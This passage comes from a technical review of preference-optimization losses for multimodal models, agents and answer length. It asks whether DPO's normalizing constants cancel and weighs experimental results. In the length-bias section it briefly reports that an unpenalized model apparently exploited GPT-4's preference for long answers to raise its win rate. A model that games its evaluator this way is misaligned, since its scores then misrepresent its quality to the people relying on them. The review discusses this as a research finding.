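| DPO | 71.3 | 12.9 | 49.0 |
| mDPO | 80.6 | 19.9 | 50.0 |
| SymMPO | 82.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |

On AMBER, mDPO scored 9.3 points higher than DPO, even though its image loss omits the constant. SymMPO, whose comparisons let the constant cancel, scored 2.0 points higher than mDPO. The pattern was the same for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, which scored 69.2 percent with DPO, 83.8 with mDPO and 84.9 with SymMPO. SymMPO's apparently larger lead on MMHal-Bench amounts to seven answers out of 96.

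DPO did best on Object-HalBench, which Liu and colleagues attribute to gaps in their caption-based training data. Using the same model but different data, Wang and colleagues had found that mDPO did better than DPO, with hallucinations in 35.7 percent of responses compared with 49.0 percent. Changing the data and training setup moved DPO's score by 36 points and reversed the order of the two methods. We can therefore learn very little from a difference of 0.4 points between mDPO and SymMPO.

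### Which losses account for the gains

Liu and colleagues removed SymMPO's losses one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives a better idea of where the improvements come from.

| Version of SymMPO | AMBER accuracy | Object-HalBench, responses with hallucinations | MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| No pair loss | 81.7 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
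| No margin-consistency loss | 82.0 | 21.1 | 54.2 |
| No anchor loss | 79.5 | 21.6 | 59.4 |

SymMPO's pair loss replaces mDPO's comparison across images. Without it, SymMPO still beat mDPO on AMBER and had fewer hallucinations on Object-HalBench. So, at least on these two tests, SymMPO's lead over mDPO does not depend on the comparison that makes the constants cancel. Removing the anchor worsened results the most in all three columns, even though the anchor's constant does not cancel either.

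Wang and colleagues' tests on Bunny, the 3-billion-parameter model, show that an image loss can help despite the missing term. On Object-HalBench, 44.3 percent of responses contained hallucinations after DPO. Adding only the anchor lowered this to 40.3 percent, adding only the image-swap loss lowered it to 34.3 percent, and adding both lowered it to 27.0 percent. On questions with false premises about the image, the model scored 1.50 out of 6 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Domain experts who compared answers from the two models preferred DPO's only 11 percent of the time. However, mDPO's descriptions on AMBER covered 67.4 percent of the objects present, compared with 74.1 percent for DPO.

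#### Changing the second image

Liu and colleagues also varied the second image, using similar photographs, noisy copies, crops, synthetic images and completely black ones. SymMPO beat mDPO with every type except black images. We can infer little about the size of c from this exception, because black images also leave SymMPO without an informative second answer. Otherwise, if omitting c were the main problem, we might expect mDPO to be at its greatest disadvantage with black images, because the same question probably has very different constants for a photograph and a black image.

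The choice of image matters for mDPO too. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a small crop, the share of responses with hallucinations on Object-HalBench rose from 27.0 to 40.7 percent. Larger variation in c could have contributed, but nobody measured c in these runs.

### IC-VCO and the methods it competes with

Deng and colleagues compared more methods on two other models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision. They trained each on synthetic second images and then on edited ones. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks. S-VCO, the method of Wu and colleagues, makes all its comparisons across contexts.

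| Method | Interleave, synthetic | Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

mDPO and SymMPO are less than 0.2 points apart in every column, and each leads twice. This comparison is fairer to mDPO than the earlier one because Deng and colleagues gave it the second image's answer as well, and removed the loss for which SymMPO needs extra rejected answers. With the data closer to equal, SymMPO's advantage disappeared. S-VCO beat SymMPO on OneVision and lost to it on Interleave.

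IC-VCO came first in every column, but it changes much more than the treatment of the constant. On Interleave with edited images, it led SymMPO by 1.24 points. About two thirds of that lead came from BLINK, a visual perception test in which some questions involve several images. IC-VCO trains on two images at a time, so an advantage there is unsurprising. It did worse than every other method on AMBER's questions about relations, scoring 70.5 percent in this setting compared with 79.2 for S-VCO. Deng and colleagues suggest this is partly because few of the edits changed a relation, but IC-VCO also trailed on these questions with synthetic images.

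Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered its average from 63.35 to 61.15, below mDPO's. Removing the single-image comparison lowered it to 62.69, removing the distillation loss to 63.04, and removing the token mask to 63.10. Like SymMPO, IC-VCO depends most on a loss in which the constant does not cancel.

### Regrouping the same four rewards

Deng and colleagues also tested the mismatch more directly. They replaced DPO's comparison of two answers under one image with a comparison of one answer under two images. The average score fell by 1.97 points with synthetic images and 0.56 points with edited ones. They then used IC-VCO's two-image context to compare the same answer under the instructions "respond based on the first image" and "respond based on the second image". This also lowered the average score, but by less.

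The pattern fits the strict view. The harm was smaller where the contexts were more alike, as we would expect if c were smaller there. Edited images closely resemble their originals, and the two instructions differ by one word. But the edited dataset also has different answers and uses token masks, so the size of c is not the only thing that changed.

More importantly, the test changes which errors the loss can detect. Let y be the right answer for image m and y′ the right answer for m′, and suppose that training has produced these implicit rewards:

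| Answer | With m | With m′ |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | −2 |
| y′ | 1 | 3 |

Comparing across each row, as the image-swap loss does, gives a margin of 2 in the right direction for both rows. Comparing down each column, as DPO does, gives −1 for m and 5 for m′, which shows that training has favored the wrong answer for m. Most benchmark questions require the right answer for one image, so DPO's comparison matches them better even if c is exactly zero.

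Both methods use the same four rewards, so the margins sum to 4 either way. When the image-swap loss runs in both directions, as here, the two losses also have the same total gradient at the start of training, because every weight is 0.5. Their updates differ only once the margins become unequal. With c at 2, the corrected image-swap loss would instead start with a weight of 0.12 on the first row and 0.88 on the second, where the offset has the opposite sign. Switching to DPO's grouping is therefore a different change from restoring the missing term, and we can't infer from its benefit what restoring the term would do.

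### The missing experiment

To test the effect of omitting the constant, one could train two models with the same images, answers, labels, anchors and training settings. One would use the loss −log σ(u) and the other −log σ(u + ĉ), where ĉ estimates the leftover term for each pair. None of the image experiments above includes this comparison.

ĉ is hard to obtain. Nguyen and colleagues attach a small network to the language model to predict log Z for each context, and block its gradient from reaching the rest of the model. The difference between two predictions corrects the comparison, so that a token gets less credit when the text before it was already better. The same method would fail for images if the original image were preferred in every pair. The network could then lower the loss by predicting a large ĉ for every pair, which would shrink the weights toward zero, and the policy would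 learn nothing.

The estimate therefore has to come from rewards on a scale that all images share. With ratings of single answers, a value network like the one Richemond and colleagues built for DRO could learn the constant for each image. Another option is to sample answers from the current policy, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) does for a different training objective. For DPO's constant, the estimate would be the average of

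π_ref(y|m, x) · exp(r(m, x, y)/β) / π_θ(y|m, x).

If the policy were already optimal, every sample would give exactly Z, so one would be enough. At the start of training, however, the policy equals the reference, so the estimate is a plain average of exp(r/β), which needs infeasibly many samples when β is small.

The similarity weights that Yin and colleagues use cannot replace the estimate. Swapping two prompts changes the sign of c but leaves the distance between them the same, so the distance can at best suggest the size of c, but not its sign.

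Multiple-choice questions would avoid most of these difficulties. If the model can give only four answers, Z is a sum of four terms and the offset c can be computed exactly. A reward model could score each answer under each image, and the winner could be drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that the damaged image sometimes wins. Because any offset changes the size of the updates, a third model should be trained with the same values of ĉ shuffled among the pairs. To show that the correct offsets matter, the model trained with them would have to outperform the one trained with shuffled offsets.

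The researchers should then repeat the experiment with labels that always favor the original image, as most developers' labels do. If the correct offsets helped only with the drawn labels, the constant would matter for judgments of quality, but developers could keep omitting it when they choose the winner themselves.

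## Whether diverging conversations still share a context

Developers also use preference pairs to train agents, language models that work through a task over many turns by calling tools, browsing websites or talking to people. Each turn begins in a state, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far. The model's action and the environment's response then become part of the next state. For agents, a preference pair consists of two trajectories, such as a successful and a failed attempt to buy the same shoes.

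Both attempts start from the same instruction, but after one turn the first may have reached a page of running shoes and the second an empty page. They share a context if a whole trajectory counts as one long answer, but if each action counts as a separate answer, only the first actions share one. Researchers disagree about which view fits DPO's derivation. The answer depends mainly on whether the environment's replies are random.

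### A constant for every state

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that ordinary DPO does not suit multi-turn tasks. The usual training goal penalizes the policy at every turn for departing from the reference policy. Applying DPO's formula to a single turn gives the reward of action a in state s as

r(s, a) = β log(π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s).

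To compare two trajectories, we would add up the rewards in each and subtract one total from the other. The constant for the first state cancels because both trajectories start there. The constants for later states seem to remain, since those states differ between the trajectories.

Shi and colleagues therefore change the penalty. Their method, DMPO, looks at how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action, instead of what it chooses in each state. Let d(s, a) be the share of all turns that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with each turn counting γ (gamma) times as much as the one before. The new goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy's d and the reference policy's. Its solution is

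d_r(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Because d sums to one over all state-action pairs, Z is now the same number for every state.

However, a trajectory with five turns still contains more copies of β log Z than one with three. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's discounted total by 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), where T is its number of turns. This leaves one β log Z in each trajectory, so the two cancel.

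DMPO needs only the ratio of the policy's d to the reference policy's. The environment's probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving the policy's probability ratios for all actions up to that turn. After collecting terms, the loss is

−log σ(Σ φ(t, T_w) · β log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] − Σ φ(t, T_l) · β log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]),

where the first sum covers the preferred trajectory, the second covers the rejected one, and φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T), counting turns from zero. The first action always has a weight of 1, and later actions have less. With three turns and γ at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Even with γ very close to 1, they are 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

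#### Where the derivation is approximate

Dividing by length changes the assumption about preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry model to a discounted average reward per turn instead of a total. An agent that earns one point in each of two turns therefore ties with one that earns one point in each of four. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that Shi and colleagues do not justify this division. They also call it a mistake to discount the rewards in the preference model, since d already includes the discount. This second objection is weaker because the discount in d cancels when DMPO takes the ratio, and discounting the rewards matches the total that the agent is supposed to maximize.

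A deeper problem is that the visit frequencies in the solution may be impossible for any policy to produce. Suppose that every task has two turns. The model has only one possible first action, then chooses between a good answer with a reward of 2 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference policy chooses each answer half the time. With beta set to 1 and no discounting, the formula assigns 19 percent of all turns to the first turn and 81 percent to the second. No policy can produce this split, because every trajectory has one first turn and one second turn, so each must make up half of all turns.

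Shi and colleagues acknowledge that each state contains the previous one, which limits the possible visit frequencies. They write that no loss can rigorously optimize the goal in general, and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

### Fixed replies make the later constants cancel

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) make the opposing argument in *From r to Q*, which rederives DPO one token at a time. In this derivation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

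The single-turn formula above treats each turn as if the task ended there, but an action also matters because of where it leads. Let V(s) be the best value that the penalized objective can reach from state s to the end of the task. The optimal policy judges an action by r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state. With this sum in place of the reward, the normalizing constant satisfies β log Z(s) = V(s), and

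r(s, a) + V(s′) = β log(π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s).

Moving V(s′) to the right and adding up all the turns gives

total reward = total implicit reward + [V(s₀) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + … + [V(s_{T−1}) − V(s_T)].

This sum telescopes because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. V(s_T) is zero because no reward remains after the final state. Only V(s₀) is left, and it cancels when we compare two trajectories that start in the same state, even if their lengths differ.

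The table shows two trajectories with beta at 1.

| Trajectory | Values of the states | Rewards | Implicit rewards | Total reward | Total implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two turns | 2, 3, end | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B, three turns | 2, 1, 0.5, end | 0, 0, 1 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

Each trajectory's total implicit reward is lower than its total reward by 2, the value of the shared start. The gap between the two trajectories is therefore 3 by either total, even though they pass through different states and have different lengths.

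Shi and colleagues are right that every state has its own constant, but this isn't a problem when replies are deterministic. Developers can then treat the whole trajectory as one answer, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) does by defining a single constant for each query. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also extends DPO to deterministic decision processes, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) mentions robotics as another setting where such methods can apply.

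The objection still appears in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to use a command line. The paper adopts DMPO on the grounds that standard DPO ignores the changing states and is "mathematically suboptimal" for multi-turn tasks. The telescoping sum resolves this objection to the extent that commands give reproducible output.

### Random replies leave luck in the comparison

The argument fails when replies are random. *Skill or Luck?* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses a lottery to explain why. The player picks the numbers but does not control the draw, so the player's choices alone cannot explain the winnings.

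Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out the consequence for DPO. When the reply is random, the policy can judge an action only by the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)]. The sum no longer telescopes completely, and each turn leaves behind

V(s′) − E[V(s′)].

This quantity is positive when the reply is luckier than expected and negative when it is unluckier. With at least 90 percent probability, the total for a trajectory is at most four times the square root of the summed variances.

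Suppose a tool returns heads or tails with equal probability. The model earns a reward of 6 after heads and 0 after tails, or 2 if it skips the tool. Beta is 1, the reference policy uses the tool half the time, and only one answer is possible after each reply. Using the tool is worth 3 on average, 1 more than skipping it, so the optimal policy uses it 73 percent of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trajectory with heads beats skipping the tool 98 percent of the time, and one with tails beats it 12 percent. The model made the same choice in both, so its implicit rewards are the same and DPO has to fit one margin to both results. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, using the tool wins 55 percent of them overall, and the best-fitting margin is 0.20. The trained model then uses the tool 55 percent of the time instead of 73 percent.

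The leftover term is 3 after heads and −3 after tails. Adding it to the correct margin of 1 gives 4 and −2, the true gaps in reward. Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The leftover terms average to zero, but they don't cancel in the loss because the logistic function is not linear.

Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the leftover term, which would then correct each margin in the loss. This resembles DRO, except that the missing quantity is luck. They leave this to future work and note that without the correction, their loss is biased for conversations with people or other language models.

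### Why math agents ignore the tool's text

Their experiments avoid the problem. A model solves math problems over up to six turns by writing Python code, and an interpreter returns the result. The code usually determines that result completely, so the leftover term is zero. The resulting loss, multi-turn DPO (M-DPO), is

−log σ(Σ β log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] − Σ β log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]),

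with the preferred trajectory in the first sum and the rejected one in the second. (The paper prints them the other way around, which would reward the wrong trajectory.)

Each sum covers only the model's own text. The program masks the interpreter's output, so the model can read it but it does not count toward the loss. Because the interpreter produces this output, its probability is the same under the policy and the reference policy and cancels from the ratio. If developers score the output as though the model had written it, training can lower the loss by changing how well the model predicts the interpreter's output, without improving the model's code. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) also treats tool replies and the user's messages as part of the state.

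Xiong and colleagues compared M-DPO with a version of DPO that did not mask the output. They trained both over several rounds on newly generated trajectories. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder problems).

| Starting model | GSM8K, no masking | GSM8K, M-DPO | MATH, no masking | MATH, M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 81.7 | 83.9 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
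| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 79.1 | 81.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.2 | 86.3 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

M-DPO did better in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. This is good evidence for masking, but both versions treat the trajectory as one answer, so the comparisons do not test whether the constants for later states cancel. Keeping the same reference policy in every round, instead of updating it, had a larger effect, lowering Gemma 1.1's scores with M-DPO to 79.9 and 48.0.

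### DMPO against ordinary DPO

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments. Agents shop in WebShop, carry out elementary science experiments in ScienceWorld and do household tasks in ALFWorld. The preferred examples were expert trajectories. In the first test, the rejected trajectories came from a fine-tuned model and contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards, with separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

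| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2 7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral 7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, by at most 0.025. In a second test, the researchers removed the noisy trajectories and compared DMPO with Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories with equal weights. On WebShop, DMPO scored 0.701 and ETO 0.698. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar tasks and 0.617 to 0.611 on unfamiliar ones.

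These gains may come from giving later turns less weight in the ordinary trajectory loss, as DMPO does, rather than from canceling a constant. The lower weight is useful if failed attempts end in repetitive nonsense. The best value of γ was smaller with noisy data than with clean data, which fits this explanation. DPO's performance on ScienceWorld also fell quickly as the noisy rejected trajectories became longer, while DMPO's held up. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the division by length, but the lower weight on later turns could have the same effect.

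### Equal-length segments

Ma and colleagues compare conversation segments with the same number of turns, so they don't have to divide by length. Their method, Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization (SDPO), trains agents for SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals act out a social situation, such as a negotiation.

SDPO starts with a conversation in which the agent did poorly on its goal. GPT-4o identifies a turn that went wrong, and the agent continues the conversation five times from just before that turn. GPT-4o selects the segment of the best continuation that contributed to its success. SDPO pairs this segment with the same number of turns from the original conversation. The dataset contains 1,019 pairs, and 89 percent of the segments have three turns.

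SDPO's loss adds up the implicit rewards in each segment. Ma and colleagues start from DMPO's derivation, in which each turn has one β log Z term, so segments of equal length have the same number of these terms and they cancel. But the published loss doesn't follow from this derivation. DMPO's ratio for each turn includes the choices at all earlier turns, so a sum over three turns should count the first choice three times, the second twice and the third once, whereas SDPO counts each choice once.

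The telescoping derivation does give equal weights, but it does not require equal lengths. Its difficulty with SDPO is that the segments stop before the end of the conversation, where V is not yet zero. Whether this matters depends on what the label compares. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) distinguishes two models of such judgments:

- In the partial-return model, people compare the rewards earned within the segments. The difference between the values of the two final states is then missing from the loss.
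- In the regret-based model, people judge how good the actions were, including the position in which they leave the agent. The final values are then part of the judgment, and nothing is missing.

SDPO's labels come from scores for complete conversations, which is closer to the regret-based model. Luck still affects those scores because the other speaker is a language model whose replies vary. Restarting just before the mistake reduces the effect of luck, since the other speaker has less opportunity to change the conversation's direction.

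#### What the SOTOPIA results can tell us

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method. GPT-4o rated how well the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship developed, from −5 to 5. The table averages both ratings over conversations with three partners (a copy of the agent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini).

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
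| Imitating expert conversations only | 5.16 |
| DPO on a single turn | 5.34 |
| DMPO | 5.43 |
| ETO | 5.45 |
| SDPO | 5.63 |

ETO and DMPO trained on the same conversations, so comparing them isolates the effect of DMPO's weights and division by length, which made almost no difference here. SDPO changed the data as well as the loss. It used the same failed conversations, but its successful examples continued from the mistake, while ETO's and DMPO's started from the beginning. It also left out many turns. We therefore can't attribute SDPO's lead to the constants canceling. The researchers ran each test only once, but SDPO also came first when they repeated the comparison with a Mistral model.

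Another test varied how many turns the program took from each conversation. The table shows the goal ratings from conversations between two copies of the agent.

| Turns from the failed conversation | Turns from the successful conversation | Goal rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Same number as the successful segment | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
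| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| All after the mistake | All after the mistake | 8.19 |

Training collapsed when the failed segment was longer than the successful one (three turns against one, or five against three). Ma and colleagues see the poor results for unequal segments as a sign that the constants matter. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that the loss lowered the probability of more turns than it raised. The last row also fits the telescoping account. Its two segments could differ in length, but both ran to the end of the conversation, and they worked better than the shorter unequal segments.

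### Scoring only some turns or tokens

Comparing only part of two trajectories gives the exact difference in implicit reward only if the omitted parts have the same total implicit reward. In the earlier example, trajectories A and B differ by 3, but their last turns differ by only 0.5. It is probably harmless to omit an exchange of pleasantries, but not an early decision that determined the outcome.

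Implicit rewards can help find the steps that matter. A's first action earned no reward, but its implicit reward was 1 because it led to a better state. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards were low for the wrong words and changed little elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues present this as a qualitative result based on a few examples.

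Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, build a training method on the same idea. They train a small model with DPO and use it to score every token in the dataset. They then train a larger model on only the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens in each preferred answer and the lowest-scoring 30 percent in each rejected answer.

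This selection keeps the tokens that agree most with the label, so their scores exaggerate the average difference between the answers. The larger model's loss also omits the reference policy and divides by the number of selected tokens, so it no longer compares implicit rewards. The derivation may justify how the method scores tokens, but not the loss it applies to them.

The method still had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general instructions, for all five models tested. With Llama 2 13B, for example, its win rate was 15.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for DPO. On mathematics and programming, however, it led in only 40 percent of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that these tasks need a coherent chain of reasoning, and that training on scattered tokens interrupts it.

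### Comparing actions in the same state

Even when the constants cancel, a label on a whole trajectory does not identify which step caused the success or failure, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* points out. Some recent work on agents therefore returns to comparing single actions. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) follow an expert's trajectory and have the model propose four actions at each state. They discard invalid proposals and any that match the expert's action, then keep the one the model assigns the highest probability. The loss trains the model to prefer the expert's action to this likely mistake.

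Both actions follow the same history, so V(s) cancels no matter what happens afterward. Random replies cause no bias either, as long as the label reflects how good each action is on average. A label based on one lucky outcome would reintroduce bias. Chen and Yuille avoid relying on outcomes by assuming that the expert's action is always better, although a different action might sometimes be just as good.

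On retail tasks from τ-bench, which mix tool calls with messages from a user, the method raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7 percent after imitation to 41.4 percent. Comparing actions in the same state may account for only part of this gain, because the method also kept an imitation loss and rewrote actions in several formats. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from groups of sampled attempts, reached 40.0 percent.

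In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) instead looks for the point where existing trajectories diverge. Filtering for correct actions left only 161 preference pairs. On 375 tasks from τ²-bench, a guide to which tools should follow one another raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and adding DPO raised it to 0.355. The pairs came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gain might not carry over to new tasks.

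## Whether summed scores favor long answers

As with trajectories, the normalizing constant Z(x) cancels even when two answers to the same prompt differ in length, because it sums over possible answers of every length. DPO's derivation does not require a length correction.

Even so, several groups found in 2024 that DPO made models' answers longer. For *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two public human preference datasets. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

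Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- The labels may favor long answers, and the model learns this preference.
- The implicit reward adds up one log-ratio per token, which may give long answers an unfair advantage in the loss.
- Training may change how the model treats answers unlike any in the dataset, where no label corrects it.

Only the explanation based on the sum would mean that DPO compares the wrong quantity.

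### A small bias in the labels

Park and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries. The table gives answer lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Preferred, mean | Rejected, mean | Preferred, median | Rejected, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 |

DPO does more than copy the preferred answers. Its optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), so a small β magnifies small differences in reward. This could explain how gaps of only 3.9 and 2.7 tokens can double the length of a model's answers.

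For a rough estimate of the increase in length, suppose that each extra token adds a small amount a to the reward and that answer lengths for a given prompt have variance s². Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferred answers are then about a·s² tokens longer than rejected ones. If lengths are roughly normal and vary as much in the reference policy's answers as in the dataset's, the optimal policy's answers are a·s²/β tokens longer than the reference policy's. The expected increase is therefore the length gap in the data divided by β. For the dialogues, this is 39 tokens with β at 0.1 and 78 tokens with β at 0.05, which is about a doubling.

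Park and colleagues trained models with beta values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and found that those with a smaller beta wrote longer answers. This fits the calculation, but a smaller beta also lets the policy move further from the reference in every other respect.

### A penalty for each token

Park and colleagues changed the training goal to subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Putting r − α|y| in place of r in DPO's derivation and solving for r gives

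r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|.

Z(x) now includes the penalty, but it is still the same for every answer to x. It cancels, and the loss becomes

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The penalty adds a known offset to each margin. With α at 0.01 and a preferred answer that is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, the offset is 0.6, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If the preferred answer is 60 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.65. The model therefore learns more from pairs whose preferred answer is shorter. The developer has chosen to discount a preference for longer answers that people may really have, rather than to repair an error in DPO.

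GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same beta, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. To control for length, Park and colleagues also compared penalized models trained with a low beta to unpenalized models trained with a beta of 0.5, whose answers were about as long. The penalized models' win rates were higher by close to 20 percent on dialogues and 15 percent on summaries. Because beta also differed, these gains can't be attributed to the penalty alone, but the comparison shows that with a penalty, developers can let the policy move further from the reference without getting long answers.

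Without the penalty, answers to the dialogue prompts became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that the unpenalized model's win rate peaked early because the model had quickly exploited GPT-4's own bias toward long answers.

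Real training can end far from the optimum, as it did for the penalized models. At the optimum, with α at 0.01 and beta at 0.1, the penalty should divide the relative probability of an answer 60 tokens longer by exp(6), or about 400. The small bias in the labels could not offset this, yet the penalized models still wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model. The calculation for the labels therefore gives only the lengthening they could cause at the optimum, which may differ from the lengthening they caused in training.

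### What adding up more tokens does

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss itself also contributes to long answers. They say that DPO overestimates the reward of a preferred answer when it is longer than the rejected one, because the longer answer has more log-ratios to add up, and underestimates it when the preferred answer is shorter.

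Whether summed scores favor long answers depends on the signs of the log-ratios. The table shows the margin between a 200-token answer and a 100-token answer, before multiplying by beta.

| Average log-ratio per token (preferred, rejected) | Margin if the preferred answer is longer | Margin if the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.01, −0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.01, −0.02 | 0 | 3 |

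Long preferred answers get a larger margin only when both answers have become more probable, as in the top row. In DPO, both answers often become less probable, as in the bottom row. A larger margin also reduces a pair's weight in the gradient, so it does not by itself make the model learn more from that pair.

Length does affect how many tokens an update reaches. An update raises the probability of all 200 tokens in a 200-token preferred answer, and nearly all of those tokens are also choices to keep writing. It lowers the probability of just as many tokens in a rejected answer of the same length. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the increases and decreases should roughly balance if preferred and rejected answers are equally long on average. The sum would then add no length bias beyond what is already in the labels.

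Models can also become wordy without a summed score. Lamparth and colleagues cite many studies in which RLHF led to longer answers even though it used a separate reward model, which gives a whole answer one score.

### SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly selects as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains. It then adds up the log-ratios of only those tokens.

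Suppose a preferred answer has four tokens with log-ratios of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and a rejected answer has two tokens with log-ratios of 0.2 and 0.1. DPO's difference, before multiplying by beta, is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. SamPO picks two of the preferred answer's four tokens at random. Their sum averages 0.4, so the difference averages 0.1.

SamPO makes the token counts equal, but the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel. Each implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). On average, SamPO counts half of the preferred answer's implicit reward and all of the rejected answer's, so half of β log Z(x) is left over.

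To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and shorter in the other. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each set and on the full data. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The starting model scored 49.69.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
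| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

DPO and SamPO had the same labels in each row, so this comparison separates the effect of the loss from that of the labels. The loss clearly mattered when the preferred answers were shorter. The starting model scored 37.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. That score fell to 6.0 with DPO and 33.9 with SamPO.

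However, this does not show that DPO favors long answers. In both sets, length alone predicts every label, so a model can lower the loss without learning anything about quality. The DPO model may have collapsed because it learned to write too little. The benchmarks measure accuracy, so they can't show whether this happened.

In the other experiments, SamPO's answers were not always shorter than DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu model's answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. SamPO's length-corrected win rate was 17.6 percent, against 15.0 for DPO. With Pythia 2.8B, SamPO cut dialogue answers from DPO's 250 tokens to 113, but its Reddit summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54). SamPO had the higher win rate on both tasks. If the sum were the main cause of long answers, we would expect SamPO to have shortened the summaries too.

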